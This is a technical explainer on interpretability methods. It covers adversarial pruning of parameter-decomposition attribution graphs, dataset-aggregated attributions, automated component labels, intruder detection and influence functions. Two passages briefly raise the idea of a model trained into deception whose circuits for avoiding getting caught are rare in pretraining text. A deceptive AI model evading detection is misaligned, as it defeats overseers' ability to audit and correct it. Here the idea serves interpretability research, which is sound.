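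The other pathway starts at "lost". Several verb-related subcomponents in layer 0 feed the layer 2 verb subcomponent from the "I'd like to do something like this" example. That verb subcomponent feeds another in layer 2's second MLP matrix that is often important when an object pronoun is about to follow. The two pathways suggest a simple explanation in which one supplies "female", the other supplies "pronoun", and the model predicts "her".

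Plain pruning finds almost exactly this explanation. It keeps six subcomponents, four from the gender pathway and two from the verb pathway. With only these six running, the model also predicts "her" in a related prompt, "The lady lost her crown".

Under adversarial masking, however, the probability of "her" falls from 0.895 to below 0.0005. Testing with random masks doesn't reveal this drop. When the researchers pruned with random masks instead, the resulting graph had 14 subcomponents, and the probability still fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masking.

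The 150-node graph is much more robust but still incomplete. Its adversarial probability of 0.443 is below the model's 0.586, so some of the relevant computation must lie outside the graph. Bushnaq and colleagues treat probabilities far above the model's as further evidence against the graphs from plain pruning, but their 150-node graph also gives "her" a probability of 1.000 with plain masks.

For "The prince lost his crown", adversarial pruning leaves 160 subcomponents. The princess graph has 150, and 95 of them reappear here at the same positions, including those of the verb pathway. The subcomponents that carried "female" are absent. Plain pruning again leaves six subcomponents. The four that carry information from "prince" respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones.

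Running these six nodes on the princess prompt gives "his". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts male pronouns by default unless something contradicts them. The ablation that turned "her" into "his" supports this more strongly than the six-node graph does, because it used the full model, but two prompts are still limited evidence.

### Closing an angle bracket

For "< u , v >", adversarial pruning leaves 158 subcomponents and plain pruning leaves 14. The 14-subcomponent graph predicts ">" with plain masks but fails completely with adversarial ones.

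Both graphs contain the two MLP subcomponents described earlier. Removing both lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. Much of the lost probability goes to other delimiters such as ")", so they seem to help select the type of bracket more than to signal that a bracket is open.

The larger graph also shows how information about "<" reaches "v". In layer 1, attention moves it partly through the general previous-token behaviour and partly through the behaviour that attends to boundaries in the text. This information then helps activate a query in layer 2 that matches keys for opening delimiters, so layer 1's output influences where layer 2 attends.

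Bushnaq and colleagues checked each layer's role by removing the graph's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the full model. Without those in layer 2, the probability of ">" falls to 0.02 while that of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279. Removing those in layer 3 lowers the probability of ">" only to 0.498 if they keep one subcomponent that has very strong edges to many others. Removing that subcomponent too essentially destroys the prediction, probably because it sets the typical size of later activations.

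The layer 1 result is the best evidence for adversarial masking. Removing the layer 1 subcomponents from the full model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. Removing them from the graph lowers it to 0.021 with adversarial masks but leaves it at about 1.000 with plain masks. A researcher who relied on plain masks would have concluded that this prediction doesn't need layer 1's attention output.

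### Why a small sufficient set is not an explanation

If the effects of some subcomponents cancel each other out, plain pruning can remove them even though they matter. In an invented example where contributions to the log-odds of "her" are additive, six chosen subcomponents contribute +2.1. Many others contribute +8 in total, while a third group, which makes other words more likely, contributes −9.75.

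| Masks | Log-odds of "her" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.1 + 8 − 9.75 = 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Plain: remove both large groups | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| Random: remove about half of each group | 2.1 + 4 − 4.875 = 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial: remove only the group favouring "her" | 2.1 − 9.75 = −7.65 | 0.0005 |

The six are enough to produce "her" only because plain masking also removes everything that opposes them. The full model includes those opposing contributions, and other subcomponents have to outweigh them. Listing only the six leaves out most of what determines the probability. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about the real six-node graph, whose subcomponents don't suppress the pathways that lead to other words.

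Standard measures of circuit quality can miss this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses two that come from Marks and colleagues. If $m(C)$ is a score with only the circuit running normally, $m(M)$ the score of the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ the score with everything ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1. If "her" has almost no probability when everything is ablated, the six-node graph scores about 0.895/0.586 = 1.5, so it passes any test that requires only a high score. The other measure, completeness, checks whether the behaviour disappears when one ablates the circuit itself. The six-node graph would probably pass that test too, since removing one of its subcomponents already changes "her" to "his". Neither measure tests what happens when only some of the parts outside the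 circuit stay active.

A sufficient set need not be unique either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong circuit non-uniqueness as the case where two circuits share few connections but both reproduce a behaviour within a small tolerance. In that case, we can't tell from sufficiency alone which circuit describes the model.

There is direct evidence that pruning can even find circuits for behaviour a model doesn't have. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most weights fixed at zero and pruned them to small circuits for specific tasks. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program applied nearly the same pruning to similar small models in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. In one nonsense task, the circuit had to predict "is" after a text with a male name, such as "when leo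 went to the woods," and "when" after one with a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of predicting "he" or "she".

Another experiment in the same study used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pruning data contained only pairs of names with opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model must have matched the first name, since it was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a good loss, but many of these found only the wrong rule, which relies on the second name.

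These results are for neurons and other standard parts of a network, with all the unneeded parts removed at once. In a comment on the study, one of VPD's developers reported similar problems when pruning parameter subcomponents. The developer explained that removing many nodes from a large graph can produce almost any output if the nodes are chosen so that their effects cancel. The developer's remedy is adversarial ablation.

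The study's author expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because they usually aren't pruned by directly optimising the output loss. VPD's pruning is, so it needs the adversarial masks more. Graphs built from learned features can also be wrong for a different reason. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with known mechanisms, that cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many later layers, may replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output.

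Adversarial pruning can make the opposite error and keep too many subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 subcomponents in the princess graph probably play some role, since the optimisation would otherwise have dropped them. But a subcomponent could be kept because it protects the prediction against a combination of ablations that nobody would make in practice. The 150 are a better starting point than the six, but the researchers do not try to explain the whole graph.

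### How far to trust the decomposition

A graph is reliable only if the subcomponents it is made from are. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their subcomponents by running the decomposed model with different masks and measuring its loss on new text. They also converted each loss into recovered pretraining compute. A masked model recovers 10 percent if its loss matches the original model's loss after 10 percent of its training.

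| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| On if importance is above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| On if importance is above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Mask equal to importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| On if importance is above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

All rows except the first leave out the small remainders that the subcomponents do not capture. The small differences between the losses matter because late in training even small improvements take a lot of compute. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23, so the correct token gets about 20 percent less probability on a typical prediction.

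Random masks do better than removing all the unimportant subcomponents, probably because they leave about half of each one in place. This suggests that many subcomponents with an importance of zero still contribute a little. VPD doesn't train on plain masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it could easily achieve nearly perfect reconstruction with them if it did. That result would mean little, because it would be open to the same cancellation as the six-node graph.

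They cite an earlier project that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features and recovered 10 percent. Recovering 8 to 27 percent while decomposing every layer compares well with that, but the comparison is rough because the percentage also depends on how long each model was trained relative to its size.

Adversarial masks are a harder test. The researchers used an optimiser to choose one value of $r$ for each subcomponent, shared across 128 texts of 512 tokens. They measured the damage as the KL divergence, which is zero when the masked model gives the same probabilities as the original and grows as the probabilities move apart.

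| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the masked model typically gives the original model's predictions a bit less than half the probability the original gave them, and the text it generates is not complete nonsense. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The values for 160 and 320 steps are far above this, so there the masked model puts most of its probability on the wrong tokens. The optimiser did this by ablating only the remainders and the subcomponents that VPD marks as wholly or partly unnecessary.

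Tests of the subcomponents' usefulness give mixed results. Cao and colleagues decomposed one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They removed the components that seemed to affect a chosen feature most and measured how much that feature changed relative to others. For single features, removing VPD's components was 0.5 to 0.9 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 2.7 to 6.7 times for their own method. They selected the components with gradient estimates, which can be wrong, but the same problem applied to their own method.

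In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a Goodfire researcher tried to remove the small model's ability to predict German by changing a single number, the strength of one value subcomponent in layer 3. Training on about four German tokens was enough to make the model no better than uniform guessing on German, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights, needed 32 tokens.

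The edit also left French and Spanish almost unchanged, though the training objective protected only English. A LoRA restricted to the same weight matrix damaged both languages, so the benefit came from the subcomponent's particular direction, not just its location. The edit did damage Italian, and on closer inspection the subcomponent wasn't purely German. The researcher acknowledges that the comparison with LoRA favours the subcomponent, because the decomposition had already used a lot of German text.

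This was one hand-picked subcomponent in the model for which the researchers had tuned VPD. It shows that some subcomponents capture real structure, but the results of Cao and colleagues suggest that one can't assume this for every subcomponent or model.

### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness so that they can combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model. If the sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ explain the prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, then running the model with both sets should still give the right output on each:

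$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

The princess and prince graphs together contain 215 different subcomponents. If the explanations combine properly, these 215 should predict "her" on the princess prompt and "his" on the prince prompt. Without robustness, adding the prince graph's subcomponents could disturb the princess prediction.

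They argue, however, that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. A network may store more circuits than it has neurons, and those it isn't using on a given text still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add either +0.01 or −0.01 to an output. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a total of around 0.3 in either direction. An optimiser that removes only the negative ones leaves about 500 × 0.01 = 5, which could easily change the prediction. A test this strict would then count all 1,000 circuits as important, even though the model hardly uses them.

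This is why the optimiser has to use the same ablations on every text in a batch. The noise from a circuit varies from text to text, so ablations that exploit it on one text should fail on most others, while a real flaw in the decomposition causes damage on many texts.

The argument is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't account for a divergence of 40. The optimiser caused that damage with one set of ablations across all 128 texts, which suggests systematic flaws by the researchers' own reasoning. They agree that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and expect that better ones are possible.

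Bushnaq and colleagues propose a practical standard: consider the ablations someone would actually make. A person who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology texts and expect other texts to stay the same. They would be very unlikely to choose a combination that an optimiser needed hundreds of steps to find. This standard is reasonable for editing a model, but it is weaker support for combining explanations, because each new prompt adds another combination of subcomponents, and the researchers don't know how much robustness that requires.

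### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Even a perfectly robust attribution graph would not fully explain a prediction. Its edges show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one prompt, but not how to calculate the second from the first. It therefore can't produce any output without the original model, unlike a computational graph, which includes those calculations and which one can run on a new input.

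Suppose a target depends on two sources, $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 on the current prompt. The target could be $ab$ or $a + b - 1$. Either way, its value is 1 and its derivative with respect to each source is 1, so both edges have an attribution of 1. On a prompt where both sources are 3, the first formula gives 9 and the second gives 5. The graph for the first prompt is the same under both formulas, so we can't use it to predict the target's value on the second prompt. Saturation can also make an edge far too small even for the prompt on which it was measured.

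The missing calculations are simple where subcomponents connect linearly, and hardest to describe where neurons or attention heads lie between them. In principle, each subcomponent that feeds a neuron can change how that neuron responds to all the others.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason to hope for something simpler. If one MLP stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and also does arithmetic with months, interactions between the two would cause errors, so training should discourage them. They also measured how often two subcomponents of the first MLP matrix push strongly on the same neurons at the same token. In layer 0, most pairs hardly overlapped. Many of the large overlaps were between subcomponents in the same cluster, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything.

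Layer 1 had many more interactions, which the researchers take as a possible sign that its decomposition went wrong. The measure, which they call crude, doesn't show whether an interaction affects the model's output. Their graphs therefore show where information goes but leave most of the calculations along the way unexplained.

### Are transformers sparse enough?

VPD looks for components that matter on only a small share of tokens. When the researchers presented it online, one reader doubted that transformers are very sparse and suggested that the most important circuits may be useful on many tokens. For example, circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught might be active on perhaps one in 10,000 tokens during pretraining, but much more often if later training made the model itself deceptive. The reader was more optimistic about small transformers, because the reality they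 model can probably be described in sparse terms.

The researchers replied that VPD can find components that are important almost everywhere, such as the query-key pair behind attention to the previous token. They acknowledged that it has difficulty when several such circuits are in the same layer.

Circuits that are merely frequent should be separable in theory, because splitting them lowers the training loss whenever some tokens need one and not the other. The researchers didn't know whether the current optimisation would separate them in a real model. They also conceded that splitting two circuits that are always used together would not lower the loss.

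The previous-token pair only partly addresses the objection. It shows that VPD can represent a behaviour that is almost always active, but not that VPD can separate two such behaviours. For example, the layer 3 subcomponent whose removal destroyed the bracket prediction may only set the scale of later activations, or it may combine several functions that are needed all the time.

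## Adding up attributions over a dataset

A graph for one prompt shows how components interacted on that prompt, but not whether they usually interact that way. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues add up each edge's attributions over many texts. The result, called a dataset-aggregated attribution, is one number for each pair of subcomponents.

Adding up attributions over a dataset is appealing because the result might describe the whole model instead of one prediction. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with an interpretation that holds in every context. The network's weights seem the natural place to start, because a weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another wherever both appear. One obstacle is that a neuron contributes to different features in different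 contexts.

Even with better units than neurons, connections inferred from the weights alone would include some that the model never uses. One subcomponent's write vector may align closely with another's read vector even if the two subcomponents never both matter on the same text. Summing attributions over real texts counts a connection only where the source subcomponent is causally important.

### The sum and its two divisions

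Let $\alpha(c' \to c;\, b, t_1, t_2)$ be the single-prompt attribution from a source $c'$ to a target $c$, now with an index $b$ for the text. The aggregated attribution is

$$A(c' \to c) = \sum_b \sum_{t_1,\,t_2} \alpha(c' \to c;\, b, t_1, t_2).$$

The inner sum covers all valid pairs of positions, which can differ only for edges through attention.

These totals are hard to compare, so Bushnaq and colleagues divide them by two quantities:

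$$\hat A(c' \to c) = \frac{A(c' \to c)}{\Big(\sum_{b,\,t_1} g_{b,t_1,c'}\Big)\cdot \text{RMS}(a_c)}$$

Dividing by the source's total causal importance corrects for how often the source matters. Suppose one source matters on 100,000 tokens and contributes 0.01 on each, while another matters on 100 tokens and contributes 5 on each. Their totals are 1,000 and 500, so the first source looks stronger, even though the second contributes more per occurrence.

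Dividing by the root mean square of the target's activation corrects for the arbitrary scale of the target's read vector. Rescaling that vector multiplies the incoming edges and the root mean square by the same factor, so the normalised edges stay the same. The source's scale needs no correction, because outgoing edges don't depend on it.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that the two divisions allow meaningful comparisons across the graph. That is broadly right, but the formula can make edges into rarely active targets look stronger than they are, because the root mean square covers all tokens, including those where the target is inactive. If a target has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, its root mean square is 0.1. A source that matters only on that token and supplies the whole activation gets a normalised edge of 100. For a target whose activation is always 10, a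 source that always supplies all of it gets an edge of 1. Weak background activations should reduce the effect in a real model.

Edges through attention have a different problem, because the divisor counts each source position once while the sum includes the source's influence on its own position and every later one. In a 512-token text, a value subcomponent at the first token can affect all 512 positions, so its edge adds up its influence on all of them.

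The dataset sum also includes tokens where the source changes the target but the target makes no difference to the output. In their graphs for single prompts, the researchers include only targets with a causal importance above zero, but the sum has no such condition.

### A four-token example

Suppose the dataset has four tokens, and the source and target are at the same position each time. The contribution column shows the single-prompt attribution, which already includes the source's importance.

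| Token | Contribution | Source importance | Target activation | Contribution times target's sign | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 1 | +2 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | +1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | | 3 | 5 |

The signed sum is 1 and the source's total importance is 3. The target's root mean square is $\sqrt{(4+4+1+1)/4} \approx 1.58$, so the normalised attribution is

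$$\frac{1}{3 \times 1.58} \approx 0.21.$$

The source supplies the target's whole activation on tokens 1 and 2, and the connection looks weak only because the two contributions have opposite signs and cancel.

In a direct connection through the residual stream, such a change of sign has to come from the source. The weight $V_c^\top U_{c'}$ is the same on every token, so apart from normalisation the sum is

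$$A(c' \to c) = V_c^\top U_{c'} \sum_{b,\,t} a_{b,t,c'}\; g_{b,t,c'}.$$

If a source's activation is positive about as often as it is negative, all its edges of this kind can be close to zero, even if the weights are large. The derivative can also change sign when there are neurons or attention between the source and the target.

### The absolute-value variant

To deal with cancellation, Bushnaq and colleagues compute a second version, which replaces the target's activation with its absolute value in the backward pass. They write that it captures the "total magnitude of influence irrespective of sign". The calculation they describe does something slightly different. The derivative of $|a_c|$ is the derivative of $a_c$ multiplied by the sign of $a_c$, so the variant is

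$$A_{\text{abs}}(c' \to c) = \sum_b \sum_{t_1,\,t_2} \operatorname{sign}(a_{b,t_2,c})\;\alpha(c' \to c;\, b, t_1, t_2).$$

In the example this gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, or 0.63 after normalisation. The true sum of magnitudes is 5, or 1.05 after normalisation. Some cancellation remains because the source raises the target's activation on token 3 while that activation is negative, so the variant subtracts 1 instead of adding it.

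The variant measures whether the source, on balance, moves the target away from zero or towards it, which is useful in its own right. For example, a source that drives the emoticon subcomponent's negative response has a negative signed edge but a positive edge in the variant.

The true total is the sum of the absolute values of the contributions. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (2025) arranges attributions to a model's input features in a table with one row per example, then uses either the signed entries or their absolute values.

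For edges between subcomponents at the same position, this takes almost no extra computation, since one backward pass gives a separate gradient at every position. For edges through attention, the gradient at a source position combines the effects on several later positions, so separating them takes one backward pass per target position.

### What an average hides

An average can make a strong edge disappear. Suppose a source matters on 200 tokens, half of them in code and half in ordinary prose. It contributes +3 to a target on each code token and −3 on each prose token. The result depends on what the target is doing:

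| Target's activation | Signed sum | Absolute-value variant | Sum of magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 in code, −5 in prose | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| +5 in both | 0 | 0 | 600 |

If the target's sign differs between the contexts, the source strengthens the target's response in both, and the variant detects the connection. But a subcomponent that responds with both signs may be doing two unrelated jobs, as Bushnaq and colleagues suspect some of theirs are, and a single number would then mix the two.

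If the target is positive in both contexts, the source strengthens it in code and weakens it in prose. The signed sum and the variant are both zero, so only the sum of magnitudes shows the connection.

A connection can also be strong but rare. Suppose a source matters on 10,000 tokens. It contributes 6 to one target on ten of these tokens and nothing on the others, and it contributes 0.5 to another target on all of them. Averaged over the 10,000 tokens, the contributions are 0.006 and 0.5. The rare connection is 12 times as strong as the common one where it occurs, but its average is about 80 times smaller. Dividing by the source's importance doesn't help, because the source is common and only the connection is rare. The link from the pound sign to the word "pounds" in the fee sentence is an example.

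How rare a connection is depends on the dataset. The reader who commented on the work of Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that circuits for deception might be rare in pretraining text but common after further training. If so, an average over pretraining text could give a very low value to a connection that the later model uses often.

One remedy is to split the texts into groups before averaging. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) treats each example's attributions as a weighted ranking of the input features, groups similar rankings, and produces one explanation per group. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* keeps a single summary but can weight the examples, for instance so that every class counts equally.

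Both ideas also apply to edges between components. In the example above, separate sums for code and prose would have been +300 and −300. Splitting by known categories takes little computation, but it only reveals differences that someone thought to look for. Grouping similar graphs could reveal others, but this requires computing and storing a graph for every text.

### From an edge back to its texts

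An aggregated edge is a reason to look at particular texts. Storing every contribution in advance is impractical, since the small model has roughly a million possible edges per token. It is easier to recompute one edge when it looks interesting:

1. Collect texts on which the source is causally important.
2. Run the model on each text and compute the contributions to the chosen target.
3. Sort the contributions, keeping their signs and positions.
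4. Read the texts with the largest positive and negative contributions, and a random sample of the rest.
5. Ablate the source on some of these texts and check whether the target changes as the edge predicts.

In the four-token example, sorting puts token 1 at one end and token 2 at the other, which explains the low sum. The random sample helps avoid describing a connection only by its most extreme cases. The ablation is necessary because all the earlier numbers are gradient estimates.

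### Labelling components from example texts

An edge between two numbered subcomponents means little until we know what each one does. The usual approach is to collect texts on which a subcomponent is active, look for what the texts have in common, and write a short label.

Bushnaq and colleagues automate this. For each subcomponent, they randomly sample up to 30 places in the training data where its causal importance is above 0.1, with 20 tokens of context on either side. They give these examples to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model from Google, along with the subcomponent's layer, how often the subcomponent is important, and which input tokens and predicted next tokens tend to go with it. Gemini returns a label of about eight words and a short explanation.

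The instructions tell Gemini to give much more weight to causal importance than to activation, which can change the label. For query subcomponent 308, a list of the strongest activations would suggest "linking verbs". The researchers compared texts where the subcomponent was important with texts where it was merely active, and noticed that it usually also needs an earlier "it" or "there".

The instructions also say that positive and negative activations may have different roles. One resulting label describes a value subcomponent that "distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative)". Another label is only a note that there is no clear pattern.

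The researchers labelled the 10,000 subcomponents that were important most often. When they examined some of these by hand, they found several labels that were incomplete or wrong:

- Two query subcomponents in layer 1 tend to activate on the tokens just after the first token of a text. Their labels missed this.
- The layer 2 subcomponent that raises "her" after "lost" is often important when an object pronoun is about to follow. Its label left this out.
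- A value subcomponent in layer 3 has a label about mathematical notation in LaTeX, a typesetting language. It also activates slightly outside such notation, on words like "Appendix" and "proof".

A further discrepancy in the appendix concerns output subcomponent 362 in layer 1, which is labelled as responding to names, citations, proper nouns and formatting. When the researchers studied the angle bracket prompt, they found the subcomponent hard to interpret. It seemed to be active from some opening delimiter until some closing one, but they couldn't work out which delimiters.

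In these errors, the labels describe the words at the active positions fairly well but tend to leave out the position in the text, the next word, or an earlier event. The 20-token window makes this worse. Query subcomponent 308 can match an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and if that word lies outside the window, neither a person nor a model could find it from the example. A label is best treated as a guess about when a subcomponent matters, and checked on new texts before anyone uses it to explain an edge.

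### Intruder detection

A common way to check a label is to test predictions made from it. For sparse autoencoder features, *SAEBench* (2025) has a language model write a description from example texts and then use it to predict which other texts activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

A low score could mean that the feature is incoherent, or only that the description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore leave out the description. In their test, intruder detection, a judge sees four short texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, with some tokens highlighted in each. The judge picks the odd one out, and would be right 20 percent of the time by guessing.

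The researchers acted as the judge themselves for 56 features of a small language model and were right 65 percent of the time. About a third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features were mostly a little lower but had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, which supports using a language model as the judge.

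The human judges did better on the strongest activations, scoring 78 percent. In another version of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When given four of the strongest examples and one of the weakest, a Llama model found the odd one out 51 percent of the time. Strong and weak examples of the same feature can therefore look quite different, which is a good reason to label features from a random sample, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, and not only from the strongest examples.

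Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to compare VPD with transcoders, choosing the examples by causal importance. VPD's scores rose sharply when they ignored importances below 0.1. They consider this fair because removing subcomponents with such low importances hardly changes the masked model's loss. With this threshold, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output. This is a good result for the small model, but Cao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Gemma-2-2B and found that VPD scored at chance level.

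A component can score highly without having an interesting role. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports intruder detection on features from a protein model, where the highlighted items are residues, the amino acids that make up a protein. A simple rule based only on which residues were highlighted was right 36.3 percent of the time over 5,640 trials, compared with 34.3 percent for the language model judge. Of the 17 features that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule.

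The same shortcut would work for a subcomponent that activates on the word "it", since four texts with "it" highlighted are easy to tell from a fifth without that highlight. Passing the test shows that the subcomponent responds to something consistent, but not what the model does with the information. The test can also be too harsh on a subcomponent that follows an exact rule, such as responding to the second token of every text, because the highlighted words may have nothing in common. Comparing the judge with a rule based only on the highlighted tokens would at least show how much of a score comes from repeated words.

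### Training text as a sample

Bushnaq and colleagues compute the aggregated attributions over the training dataset and take the examples for their labels from the same data. Both procedures can therefore link a component to a list of training texts. These are not necessarily the texts that shaped the component during training, though the two are easy to confuse.

Neither procedure provides evidence for that. The weights stay fixed, and the formula doesn't involve any training step. Another sample of similar text should give similar sums. An article written after training ended can contribute as much to an edge as any training text, even though it cannot have shaped the component.

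## Finding the training examples that shaped a component

To find out which training texts shaped a component, we have to estimate how the model would differ if training had left out a particular text or given it more weight. This is called training data attribution. Looking only at the finished model can be misleading, because what a component does now may not be the reason it formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites Saphra's argument that studying only the final checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, risks misjudging where a structure came from.

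The direct way to test whether a training text shaped a component is to retrain the model without that text and see how the component changes. Testing a million texts this way would take a million training runs, so researchers usually estimate the effect from gradients. The standard estimate is the influence function, an older method from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017.

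### How an influence function works

Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ at which the average loss over $N$ texts is as low as possible. We now give one text $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the loss, which moves the lowest point slightly. The influence function estimates where it goes:

1. At the old lowest point, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight adds $\epsilon\,\nabla L(z)$, where $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$.
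2. Moving the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$ changes the gradient of the average loss by about $H\,\Delta\theta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
3. At the new lowest point the two terms cancel, so $\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$.
4. The effect on a behaviour $f$, such as the score of "pounds" in the fee sentence, is the dot product of this change with the gradient of $f$.

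Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of the text on the behaviour:

$$I(z, f) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

A positive value means that more weight on the text would strengthen the behaviour. Removing the text corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate can be. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and its loss on each number is half the squared distance between the number and the weight. The best weight is the average, 4. The loss gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the influence of the 10 on the weight is +6. Removing it should change the weight by −6/5 = −1.2, to 2.8. The true value is 2.5, the average of the other four numbers. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because removing a fifth of the data is a large change. With thousands of numbers, the relative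 error would almost disappear.

The inverse curvature converts a text's loss gradient for a weight into a distance that the weight moves. If the gradient is −1, the text's influence on the weight is 0.1 where the curvature is 10, and 10 where the curvature is 0.1. The influence is larger where the curvature is low because the weight can move further before the loss on the other texts rises enough to stop it.

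### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so for the roughly 28 million weights that VPD decomposed in the small language model, it has almost 800 trillion entries. This matrix is too large to store, let alone invert.

A common approximation is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Grosse and colleagues used in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models. It treats each weight matrix separately. Let $x$ be the input to the matrix and $d$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If $x$ and $d$ are statistically independent, the curvature splits into two much smaller matrices:

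$$H \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[d\, d^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have a million each and can be inverted separately. Independence is often a poor assumption, so EK-FAC keeps the directions from $A$ and $S$ but remeasures the curvature along each one, using the gradients of individual examples.

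The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Li, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* that large generative models are usually not at a true optimum. An influence score is therefore an estimate that only retraining can confirm.

### Making the estimate specific to a component

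Researchers can bring a component into the formula in two ways. They can restrict the gradients to the component's directions in weight space to estimate how much of a text's influence on a behaviour acts through that component. Or they can choose the component's strength, or how well it performs its function, as the quantity $f$ to estimate how the text affected the component itself.

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and training can only change their strengths. The gradient of some behaviour is (3, −1), so strengthening A by one unit raises the behaviour by 3 and strengthening B lowers it by 1. The loss gradient of a training text is (−2, −2), so strengthening either component lowers the loss on this text, and more weight on the text strengthens both. If the curvature is the identity matrix, the influence is

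$$-\big[\,3 \times (-2) + (-1) \times (-2)\,\big] = 6 - 2 = 4.$$

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the text influence the behaviour? | +4 |
| How much of this acts through A? | +6 |
| How much of this acts through B? | −2 |
| How does the text influence A's strength? | +2 |

The last answer comes from using A's strength as $f$, which has the gradient (1, 0). Ranking texts by total influence can hide large effects on individual components. For example, a text with the loss gradient (−2, −6) would strengthen both components, but its parts of +6 and −6 would cancel, giving a total influence of zero.

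In real models, the curvature links components to each other. If the Hessian in the example were

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

the parts would be +2 and −0.67, and the total 1.33. Someone who looked only at A, and used only A's own curvature of 2, would get +3 for A instead of +2. The difference arises because restricting the calculation to A treats B as fixed, while the full inverse lets both components adjust. A component-specific influence therefore depends on whether one restricts the weights before or after inverting the curvature.

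The quantity $f$ can also be more abstract than a component's strength. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes an influence function for a concept vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as sycophancy. The paper argues that using the loss on one test text as $f$, the usual alternative, makes the ranking depend too much on the wording of that text.

### When components overlap

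The split into +6 and −2 is unique because A and B are separate axes of the weight space. More weight on the text changes the model by (2, 2) per unit of weight. Suppose a decomposition also contains a component C that points along (1, 1), so that one unit of C raises the behaviour by 3 − 1 = 2. The same change can now have several descriptions:

| Description of the change | Through A | Through B | Through C | Total |
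|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units of A and two of B | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
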